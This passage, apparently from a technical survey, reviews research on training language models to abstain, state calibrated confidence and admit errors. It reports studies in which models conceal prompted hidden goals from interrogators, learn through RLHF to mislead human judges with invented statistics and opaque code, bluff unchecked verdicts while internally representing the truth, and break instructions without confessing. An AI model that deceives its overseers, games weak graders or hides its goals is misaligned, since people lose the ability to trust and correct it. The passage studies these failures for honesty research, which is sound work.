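*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the fullest test of an abstention reward. Its reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so $\lambda = 1$.

Wei and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets (NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue), with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared each answer with a reference answer.

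They compared this with four other kinds of training:

- Ordinary SFT on the reference answers.
- R-Tuning, which is SFT with "I don't know" as the target for any question the model got wrong in all 256 sampled attempts.
- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which uses the same test of knowledge but takes its targets from the model's own reasoning. For known questions the target is reasoning that reached the right answer, and for unknown ones it is reasoning that ended in "I don't know".
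- RL with a binary reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so this has the same effect as scores of 1 and 0.

The table gives Llama's results in percent, averaged over the four question sets.

| Training | Right, from memory | False, from memory | Abstained, from memory | Right, with documents | False, with documents | Abstained, with documents |
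|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 31.7 | 56.8 | 11.5 | 37.7 | 53.5 | 8.8 |
| RL, binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

SFT and RL with the binary reward both eliminated abstention, even though the RL trained entirely on the model's own answers. When the models answered from memory, binary RL increased false answers by 10 points. Changing only the score for abstaining cut false answers from 63.3% to 20.5% and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. This is the clearest evidence here that on-policy text isn't enough and that the reward has to score an abstention differently from an error.

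When answering from memory, the Llama models trained with TruthRL and R-Tuning abstained about equally often, but TruthRL's model was right on 60% of the questions it answered, against 37% for R-Tuning's. SFT can therefore teach a model to abstain, but in this case the SFT model was much worse at choosing which questions to answer. Part of the reason may be that R-Tuning still trains on reference answers, which also hurt accuracy under ordinary SFT. For Qwen, R-Tuning gave slightly fewer false answers from memory than TruthRL (11.3% against 12.9%), but only about half as many right ones (9.8% against 18.6%).

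Rejection-sampling fine-tuning barely changed Llama, even though it trained the model on its own text, which matched what the model knew. It helped Qwen more. When Qwen was given documents, its rate of false answers fell from 46.5% to 30.2%, compared with a rate of 14.6% under TruthRL. Unlike RL, rejection-sampling fine-tuning never trains the model against its wrong answers.

Fresh samples mattered as well. When Llama had documents to consult, preference tuning (DPO) on a fixed dataset left 51.1% of answers false. Repeating it on newly generated pairs lowered this rate to 31.7% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 42.8%. With TruthRL, the rate was 18.8%.

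A bonus for abstaining on questions already identified as unknown didn't improve the three-level reward, presumably because the sampled answers provided the same information.

On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the Llama model trained with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while the SFT and binary-reward models gave false answers to nearly all of them. TruthRL helped models from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The largest had the least room to improve, and its false answers on CRAG fell from 27.1% to 18.2%.

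The trained models weren't well calibrated everywhere, though. On MuSiQue, where questions require several steps, Llama answered 8.2% of questions correctly from memory and 16.0% falsely. Always abstaining would have scored higher under its training reward. Training used only CRAG, so the habit of abstaining seems to have transferred better than the judgment of when to abstain. The model also still answers too often for a user who wants answers only when they are at least 75% likely to be right.

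### Setting the penalty and keeping training stable

The threshold applies to the chance that the grader accepts an answer, which may be lower than the chance that the answer is true. Wei and colleagues replaced the model that judged answers with a text-matching program, which rejected many correct answers because of their wording. The model trained with this program abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A grader that accepts convincing bluffs instead teaches the model to answer when it should abstain.

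Even with an accurate grader, training can produce too much abstention. *KARL* (2026) reports runs in which models trained with the +1, 0, −1 reward abstained increasingly often early in training and never recovered. GRPO's rescaling contributes to this. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.01, 1 or 100. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that also contain a right answer.

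If the model then abstains in all eight attempts, every advantage is zero and there are no right answers to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a related collapse in which abstaining also disables the KL penalty that should hold the model near its starting point. Conversely, if the model never abstains, RL has no abstentions to reward.

In less extreme conditions, developers can adjust the balance between answering and abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

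A fixed penalty also builds one confidence threshold for answering into the model, although a quiz player and a doctor need different ones. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method that lets the user state the threshold $t$. Training gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for abstaining. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is $2p-1$, which is higher than the reward for abstaining exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$.

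### Rewards for stated confidence

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training with randomly drawn thresholds was unstable. It instead has the model state a confidence $q$ with every answer, and a user with threshold $t$ treats the answer as an abstention if $q$ is below $t$.

A suitable reward follows from averaging over all possible users. Let $v$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and give every threshold from 0 to 1 equal weight. With the scores above, the average is

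$$\int_0^q (2v-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2qv - q^2 = v - (q-v)^2$$

The first integral covers users who accept the answer, and the second covers those for whom it counts as an abstention. The result is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward minus the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) uses the same reward and calls it RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

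If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is $2pq - q^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, so the Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that an honest probability gets the best expected score. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. For the painter's birthplace, claiming 50% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.25, while claiming certainty gives zero.

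Some proper scoring rules fail in this role. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the danger of the log loss, which penalises a confident error without limit. Under a reward of correctness minus log loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ even when the model reports its confidence honestly. An answer the model knows is wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, so the model does better giving that than an honest answer it is unsure of. The Brier penalty, which can't exceed 1, removes this incentive.

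A developer can also train confidence with a supervised loss. *ConfTuner* (2025) has the model assign probabilities to different confidence statements, then scores them with a version of the Brier score based on whether the model's own answer was right. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the statement closest to its true chance of success. So confidence training needs a record of the model's successes and failures, but not necessarily RL. *RL-ARC* (2026) does use RL, and also draws on the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

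A model can be more honest by stating its confidence than by only choosing whether to answer or abstain. If it says "Possibly Lyon, but it's about even", it tells the user what it has grounds to believe, and the user can decide whether that is good enough.

### Long answers

A biography contains many claims, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show which ones are wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to split each answer into claims and check each one against reference documents. The answer still received a single score, which was 1 if all its claims had support and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 for giving little information, to discourage empty answers, and another 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text.

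For short questions, they gave 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering earns more on average than refusing if the chance of being right is above only 10%. Training Qwen3-4B with both kinds of reward reduced false answers on TriviaQA from 65.9% to 28.9% and raised right ones from 33.7% to 45.4%. On the much harder SimpleQA, false answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%. Before training, the model was right on fewer than 4% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted, so even this low threshold favoured abstaining on most of them.

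MiMo, the second model trained, quickly learned to refuse. Its rate of false answers on TriviaQA fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, and most of its gain in accuracy came later. A reward can apparently teach a model to stop guessing faster than it can improve the model's recall.

The long answers became more accurate and shorter. The version of Qwen3-4B below summarised its reasoning before the checker saw it.

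| Test | Supported claims, before | Supported claims, after | Claims per answer, before | Claims per answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 28.7% | 75.7% | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| Varied topics (LongFact) | 89.9% | 97.3% | 22.6 | 14.7 |
| Questions about a supplied document (FACTS Grounding) | 83.6% | 93.1% | 8.5 | 4.2 |

This was a clear improvement for biographies. Multiplying the columns gives about 6 supported claims per answer, up from 5, while unsupported ones fell from about 12 to 2. On the other two tests, supported claims fell too, from about 20 to 14 per answer in the case of varied topics.

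The all-or-nothing reward inevitably leads to some shortening. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims is fully correct 36% of the time, and one with 5 claims 77% of the time. Dropping 15 claims therefore raises the expected reward by 0.41, which is more than the maximum penalty for giving little information. Kang's conservative reward model scored facts individually, which creates a stronger incentive to keep high-confidence claims.

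Wang and colleagues also tried checking every claim in the model's reasoning. This helped with questions about supplied documents but hurt performance on LongFact. They suspect the checker treated tentative steps as final claims, so the model lost reward for considering an idea it later rejected.

### A rival that edits one layer

If the useful information is which questions the model can answer, a developer might apply it without RL. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, do this with CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning):

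1. Sample ten answers to each training question. Count the question as known if at least seven are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong, and leave out the rest.
2. Record the model's internal activations at the end of each question, and find the average difference between known and unknown questions at one layer.
3. Shift the activations further along that difference, towards "known" for known questions and "unknown" for unknown ones.
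4. Train part of that one layer to produce the shifted activations by itself.

The model never sees a target answer. The method only makes an existing internal distinction more pronounced, and abstention follows from it.

After CASAL training on 640 examples, the model tried to answer unknown questions no more often than after SFT, DPO or GRPO training on 12,800. CASAL also used less than a thirtieth of the computation per token of a common lightweight form of fine-tuning. On known questions from TriviaQA, the model refused 7.3% of the time after CASAL, compared with 7.9% before training and 17.8% after GRPO. On PopQA, however, its accuracy on known questions fell from 91.1% to 85.1% after CASAL.

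These results are evidence against the idea that abstention requires reward on sampled text, but not against the need for the model's own answers, since CASAL's labels come from them. CASAL also depends on the model already representing the difference between what it knows and what it doesn't. It can make that difference easier for the model to act on, but it doesn't teach new facts, whereas TruthRL also raised Llama's accuracy with documents, though not Qwen's. For questions like the painter's birthplace, which step 1 leaves out, a yes-or-no boundary is also less informative than a stated confidence.

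### Admitting an error after making it

A model can avoid making a false statement by abstaining. Once it has made one, honesty means admitting it. Some of the most striking results on admission come from a supervised method that *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) calls self-report fine-tuning.

The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two conversations. The assistant answers correctly in one and falsely in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on everything the assistant wrote, including the false answers, so it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

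The test was very different from the training. In four long tasks, the model's instructions gave it a hidden goal and told it to keep that goal secret. One task was to arrange travel for a group of visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, however expensive. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether the model had a hidden goal. The original model always denied it, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed goals and no false confessions. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

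Li and colleagues then varied the training to find out what produced this honesty. In one version, they kept the false answers in the conversation but trained the model only on the admissions. The model then revealed no details of its hidden goals in any of the four tasks, and in two of them it admitted to having a hidden goal much less often. Part of the effect returned when they added an instruction to answer falsely, which made the errors something the model would itself produce.

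Strictly, this wasn't on-policy training, because a prepared dataset supplied the false answers. But SFT made those answers likely under the model's own policy, so the admissions referred to a kind of error it really made. Admitting an error that someone else placed in the conversation may teach the model only to mark an answer as wrong. Li and colleagues also suggest that restoring honest admissions in a model trained to give false answers may require larger changes, which then carry over to other situations. Training a model to give false answers without teaching it to admit them lowered the accuracy of its later admissions from 99% to 72%, where chance is 50%.

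A second experiment used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer, so its apparent belief conflicted with the truth. When the training labels followed the truth, the model had to reject answers it seemed to believe, and most of the effect on hidden goals disappeared. Much of the effect returned when the labels followed the model's apparent belief instead, although the "honest" admissions were then factually wrong.

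This is the Han Solo problem again, one turn later. Training on a label that depends on a fact the model lacks teaches it to say something it has no grounds to believe, even when the statement is "my answer was false". This also fits Yang and Jia's finding that models retract answers they internally treat as incorrect. Rewards based on truth, such as TruthRL's, are less prone to this problem because they average over many questions. A model that can't tell which of its confident answers are wrong still earns the most reward by standing by the kinds of answers that are usually right. Training it only on its confident errors would remove that protection.

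The method made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, with the rate falling from 72% to 61%. Because the developer's instructions also told the model to keep its goal secret, some of its apparent honesty may be disobedience. The model also pursued its hidden goals as successfully as before. Those goals came from instructions in the prompt, and they may be easier for a model to report than goals it acquired in training.

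### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's confession training, also from 2025, applies RL to the same problem. The model first answers and is rewarded as usual. It then writes a separate confession about whether it followed its instructions, and a grader scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault doesn't lower the answer's reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding how it produced a bad answer.

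Unlike self-report fine-tuning, this method doesn't require teaching the model to make mistakes, because the model confesses to faults in answers it has just written. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The method makes bad behaviour visible but doesn't stop it, and a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. The grader also needs an independent way to establish what happened. It can check a log to see whether an agent ran the tests it claims to have run, but there may be no record of whether a birthday was a guess.

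Later work raises doubts about whether such training lasts or generalizes. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that disclosure of failures is unstable under RL, although it examined a controlled reporting task and does not estimate how common the problem is in deployed models. A model that has learned to admit failures may therefore need retesting after any further training.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or lie under pressure. The predictions barely correlated with the models' behaviour (0.04). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour taught it to make some narrow predictions, but this ability didn't transfer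 broadly, and the training also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict.

Predicting its own behaviour is harder for a model than admitting to something already in the conversation, so this doesn't contradict the confession results. But it suggests that a model's statements about itself are most trustworthy when they are about a specific answer that someone can check.

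## When on-policy reward teaches a model to bluff

The reader who objected to Goldberg's argument in 2023 had found a result that seems to show the opposite. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, including Schulman, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on answers written by contractors. They then used PPO to train it against a reward model that predicted which answers the contractors would prefer, and called the final model InstructGPT.

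OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its post announcing the InstructGPT models, that they make up facts less often than GPT-3. The accompanying figures also include the model after SFT alone.

| Model | Rate of made-up information | Score on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| After SFT | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT (SFT, then RL) | 17.2% | 0.413 |

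SFT cut the rate of made-up information by about four fifths, but the rate then more than doubled after RL. The SFT result is easy to miss because the paper's summary of its findings compares InstructGPT (21%) only with GPT-3 (41%).

### What the InstructGPT figures measure

Another reader replied that the graph behind the objection pooled three model sizes, and that the paper's appendix shows SFT making up less information than InstructGPT only at 175 billion parameters. That is a weak defence, since 175 billion was the largest size and the closest to the models that followed.

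A better reply is that the test concerned a different kind of task. Contractors checked outputs such as summaries for information that was missing from the supplied text. Goldberg had excluded such tasks from the argument because the model can see everything the annotator saw. The demonstrations contain few facts the model lacks, so they do little to teach it to guess.

TruthfulQA is closer to the disputed case. It has 817 short questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative. The last column shows InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the RL updates.

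| Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | RL | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 26.7 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion | 18.6 | 25.3 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

RL did better than SFT at every size. The ranking changed when the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. At 175 billion parameters, 15% of the SFT model's answers were then untrue, compared with 39% for InstructGPT, which was trained with added pretraining text, and 6% for the RL model trained without it. The SFT model's rate was low mostly because it said little, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. The two RL models had the same kind of reward, so the large gap between them came from the pretraining text.

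The reward may explain why RL brought back made-up information. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when collecting training data, but asked contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. RL therefore optimised for something different from what the evaluation measured.

These results rule out the claim that SFT always adds fabrication and on-policy feedback always removes it. They provide little evidence about whether SFT trains a model to guess, because nobody sorted the questions by whether GPT-3 had learned the answers.

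### Training for human approval

If the reward is a prediction of human approval, a model can earn more of it by being right or by being more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, a coding model of similar size wrote programs. Both models went through SFT on human answers or reference programs, then PPO.

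The researchers tried two rewards for the reading task. One imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that people judge programs similarly, by writing two or three simple tests.

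People then judged the outputs without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes per reading question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgments. The last two columns cover only questions that both the SFT and RL models got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, after SFT | Wrong outputs approved, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
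| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The judges spent slightly longer on the RL model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being careless.

On the reading task, both the SFT and RL models invented evidence, but the RL model did it more convincingly. In one answer it supported a wrong choice with invented economic statistics, which the judge cited as a reason to agree. The SFT model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. On the programming task, the RL model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a judge wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The SFT model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it usually failed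 the judge's first test.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The text was on-policy in every RL run, so the harm came from the reward. The judges' time limits probably made them easier to mislead, but developers collect much of their feedback from people in a hurry.

### An unchecked answer against a checked one

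Replacing human raters with an automatic check doesn't fully solve the problem, because some claims are much easier to check than others. A test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing tests can't prove that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study how this asymmetry affects RL.

A model sees a Python function and must say whether it is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function fails, which earns $r$ if the input does expose a bug. Or it can answer "correct", which earns $b$ without any check. When the function is buggy, bluffing that it is correct always earns $b$, while looking for the bug earns $r$ only if the model finds a failing input, which happens with probability $p$.

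In a group of $n$ samples for one buggy program, of which $k$ are bluffs, the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr-b)$$

Training therefore favours honest attempts when $pr/b$ is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. In one example, $p = 0.7$ and $r = 1$, and a group of eight contains four bluffs and four attempts.

| Pay for the unchecked answer | $pr/b$ | Advantage of each bluff | Average advantage of an attempt |
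|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0.8$ | 0.875 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| $b = 0.5$ | 1.4 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The model is equally good at finding bugs in both cases, but with $b = 0.8$ it learns to bluff because a guaranteed reward of 0.8 is higher than the average reward from a 70% chance of 1. These formulas leave out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that including it would shift the threshold, in one of their models as far as $b = r$.

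The abstention threshold follows the same rule. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-\lambda$, adding $\lambda$ to each reward gives $b = \lambda$ for abstaining and $r = 1+\lambda$ for a right answer. The guaranteed reward is now for abstaining, so a model that collapses says "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on code, grade-school maths with an abstention option, and Datalog, a simple logic language. In the Datalog task, the model decides whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. By design, the model earns a reward for claiming without proof that the goal follows. To earn the checked reward for saying the goal doesn't follow, the model must list everything that does.

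Some Datalog models first went through "sharpening", a round of RL that rewarded only answers with valid proofs or lists. This raised their success rate $p$. For each condition, the table gives the ratios closest to the threshold on either side, one where every run collapsed and one where every run survived. A run survived if the model still gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test items, and collapsed if it did so on 20% or less.

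| Task and starting model | $p$ before RL | All runs collapsed at $pr/b$ of | All runs survived at $pr/b$ of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
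| Maths with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. That is a good result for a rule that has no fitted constants and needs only a success rate measured before training. But many of the ranges are wide, and most of their endpoints are each based on a single run. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters.

### Why some models recovered below the threshold

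Two of the ranges lie entirely below 1, so some models stayed honest when the simple rule predicted they would bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to $p$ rising during training. The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at them. Honesty recovers if $p$ rises far enough while the model is still making attempts, but once bluffing has replaced them, the model can no longer improve at them.

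They tested this with a control they call a lottery, which rewards honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. At the start of training, it gives the same average reward as the checker, but it does not reward improvement.

In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed. Of the runs with the checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. With two-level proofs and a ratio of 0.95, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the current ratio to about 1.07. All four runs with the checker first became much less honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

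The researchers also recorded a prediction before a further set of runs had finished. For three-level proofs at a ratio of 0.92, they used their model of this race to estimate that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of these runs recovered, but they ended between 20% and 47% honest, far above the lottery runs, which ended at 0.2% or less.

This is good evidence that checking helps even when the reward is badly set. It also means two reward functions that give the same average reward at the start can produce very different models, so a developer can't judge a reward function by that average alone.

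### The early dip and the cost of overpaying

Models just above the threshold often became less honest before they improved. The cause is the programs that have no bug. "Correct" is the right answer there, so training makes it more likely, and some of this effect carries over to the buggy programs. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest only when

$$\tilde p\,r > b\,(1+\kappa), \quad \text{where} \quad \kappa = \frac{s\,c}{b}\cdot\frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

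Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate on buggy programs, weighted toward those on which the model still gives both verdicts. $W_t$ and $W_o$ measure how undecided the model is across the buggy and correct programs, respectively. The right verdict on a correct program receives $c$ more reward than the wrong one. The coupling $s$ measures how far an update on one kind of program moves the verdict on the other, compared with its effect on programs of the same kind.

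At first the model is undecided about many correct programs, so $\kappa$ is large. As it settles on the right verdict for them, $W_o$ and $\kappa$ shrink. In Datalog, the dip in honesty was small. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to between 94% and 98%. In the code task at 1.25, honesty fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A developer who stopped such a run early would reasonably conclude that the reward had failed.

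Training the Qwen coder only on buggy programs removed the dip. After ten steps, the model called 92% of buggy test programs buggy, compared with 26% when the training data also included correct programs. But by step 30 it called every correct program buggy too.

Rewarding bug-finding too heavily has a similar effect. At a ratio of 2, both coding models labeled nearly 80% of correct programs as correct after training, about the same share as before. At a ratio of 3, this share fell to 45% for the Qwen model and 52% for Phi. With $p = 0.7$ and $r = 1$, those ratios correspond to $b = 0.35$ and $b \approx 0.23$. The models had become better at reporting real bugs but much worse at recognizing when there were none, a decline that a test containing only buggy programs would have missed.

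In the code task, Bottman and Oblomkov estimate that honesty rises from the start only above a ratio of about 2.1, but the harm to correct programs begins at about 2.2. A developer would have to set the reward within this narrow range to avoid both problems.

### What the collapsed models still represent

A model that calls every goal derivable might no longer be able to tell which ones are. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the original Datalog model's activations and applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed. Given one goal that follows from the facts and one that doesn't, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

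The models had therefore kept the distinction but stopped reporting it, which is why Bottman and Oblomkov call the behaviour bluffing. However, all the activations had shifted towards "derivable", so with its original cutoff the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable goals as derivable. The probe shows that the information survived, but not that the model held a settled belief contrary to its answer.

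Such a probe may not work as well outside a controlled task. Wen and colleagues tested a different probe, built from a model's answers about whether it was a helpful AI. It detected faulty programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on the models that learned to mislead people through ordinary RL.

### Generous pay, then a cut

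If training under a checker raises $p$, a developer can begin with a reward that clearly favours honest attempts and reduce it once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest two steps:

1. Train with the checker at a ratio where $pr/b$ is above 1.
2. Measure the model's new success rate $p_t$, and cut the pay to the intended level once $p_t r/b$ is above 1 there.

They tried this with two-level Datalog proofs. After 100 steps at a ratio of 3, the success rate had risen from 0.77 to 0.866. They then cut the reward so that the ratio was 1.06, though it would have been 0.95 at the original success rate. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps. Models trained at the lower reward from the start had fallen to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering.

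The benefit was larger with three-level proofs, where sharpening served as the generous phase and raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. At the lower reward, three runs from the sharpened model never fell below 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%. Runs without the generous phase ended between 20% and 47%.

The first phase gives its full benefit only with the checker. After a generous phase with random rewards, the success rate was still 0.76. When the reward was cut, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. The recovery to 83% suggests that the generous phase helps partly by settling the other items, so that $\kappa$ is already small by the time of the cut. Each test started from only one generously trained model, and nobody has tried the schedule on ordinary factual questions.

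When both verdicts can be checked, a simpler solution is to reward only valid proof. The sharpening runs did this and stayed at least 90% honest throughout. The schedule is for cases like the correct program, where one of the honest answers has no available proof.

### Right answers with false facts along the way

Rewarding only correct answers can also do harm. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and the reward usually depends only on the final answer. When that answer is correct, GRPO makes the whole response more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning.

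*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) illustrates this with a question whose answer is Mount Everest. In its reasoning, the model places the mountain in Arizona and gives its height as 3,000 metres. It then rejects both claims and answers correctly, so training rewards the false claims along with the answer.

They trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families with GRPO, using TriviaQA and questions about stories the models had just learned. From responses that received a reward, they collected false statements and turned each into a multiple-choice question in which the false statement was one of the options. The memorisation score for a false statement $h$ is

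$$m(h) = \bar a_{\text{after}}(h) - a_{\text{before}}(h)$$

Here $a_{\text{before}}$ is 1 if the model chose the false statement just before training on the response that contained it, and 0 otherwise. The term $\bar a_{\text{after}}$ is the average of this value over the rest of training. The score is therefore the increase in how often the model chooses its own earlier error.

The score averaged 4.83 points, but only 0.17 for false statements from questions the model never trained on, so the rise isn't a general effect of RL. The probability of writing the false statement in response to the original question jumped after the update and stayed high. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact, so even a small effect per fact could matter.

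Retracting a false claim did almost nothing to stop the models from memorising it, and scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by at most 0.18 points. Methods that teach self-correction by training on a wrong statement followed by the right one may therefore teach the wrong statement as well. Leaving out the wrong statements may also have a drawback, because in self-report fine-tuning, training on the false answers made later admissions more general.

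The effect was strongest on the questions the model answered correctly least often. Rewarding a false statement also made the model less likely to abstain when Atmakuru and Goyal later asked about it, by 7.23 points on average. SFT on ungrounded text might be expected to do the same damage, but here the model wrote the text itself. A multiple-choice test may exaggerate how often the model would repeat the falsehood unprompted.

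### Does reasoning RL make models hallucinate more?

Several studies have found that models give more false answers after RL for reasoning, but not all of them isolate the effect of RL. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports much higher rates of false answers on three benchmarks after large-scale training, but some of the worse models had learned to reason through SFT on another model's chains of thought. Both these models and the others reasoned at length, and most of the errors the researchers examined came from a wrong step in that reasoning. The researchers suspect that rewarding only the final answer leaves such steps uncorrected.

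The combination of training methods may also matter. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) concludes that models trained with only SFT or only RL hallucinated more on factual questions, while SFT followed by RL reduced hallucination. The models that hallucinated more also had worse internal signals of uncertainty. If that result is general, RL alone weakens the signal a model needs to know when to abstain.

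*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that the same training could help or hurt depending on the difficulty of the question. Models had to answer questions about when things happened, and abstain if there was no answer. SFT made them overconfident even when the training data included abstentions. On the easier set, RL then increased correct abstention and reduced false answers by more than SFT did. On the harder set, the RL model rarely abstained, and it answered many questions it should have declined. The paper suggests this happened because abstaining correctly on a hard question is more difficult than guessing.

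Other experiments show that RL can sharply reduce hallucination in reasoning models if refusals earn some reward. Wang and colleagues trained two models, including MiMo-7B-RL, which had already been through RL for reasoning. Before this training, it gave false answers to 61.5% of TriviaQA questions and 51.1% of SimpleQA questions. More RL, with a small reward for refusing and none for a wrong answer, cut these figures to 26.9% and 12.4%. The model's maths scores also rose, so the added caution didn't weaken its reasoning.

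*Abstain-R1* (2026) supports this for questions that have no answer. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with RL refused such questions more reliably than a 32-billion-parameter model that was only given examples in its prompt. RL also balanced refusing and answering better than SFT on a larger set of worked examples. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a similar result by Song and colleagues, who found that RL on maths made models less likely to refuse unanswerable problems. Adding such problems to the training, with a reward for refusing, restored this behaviour.

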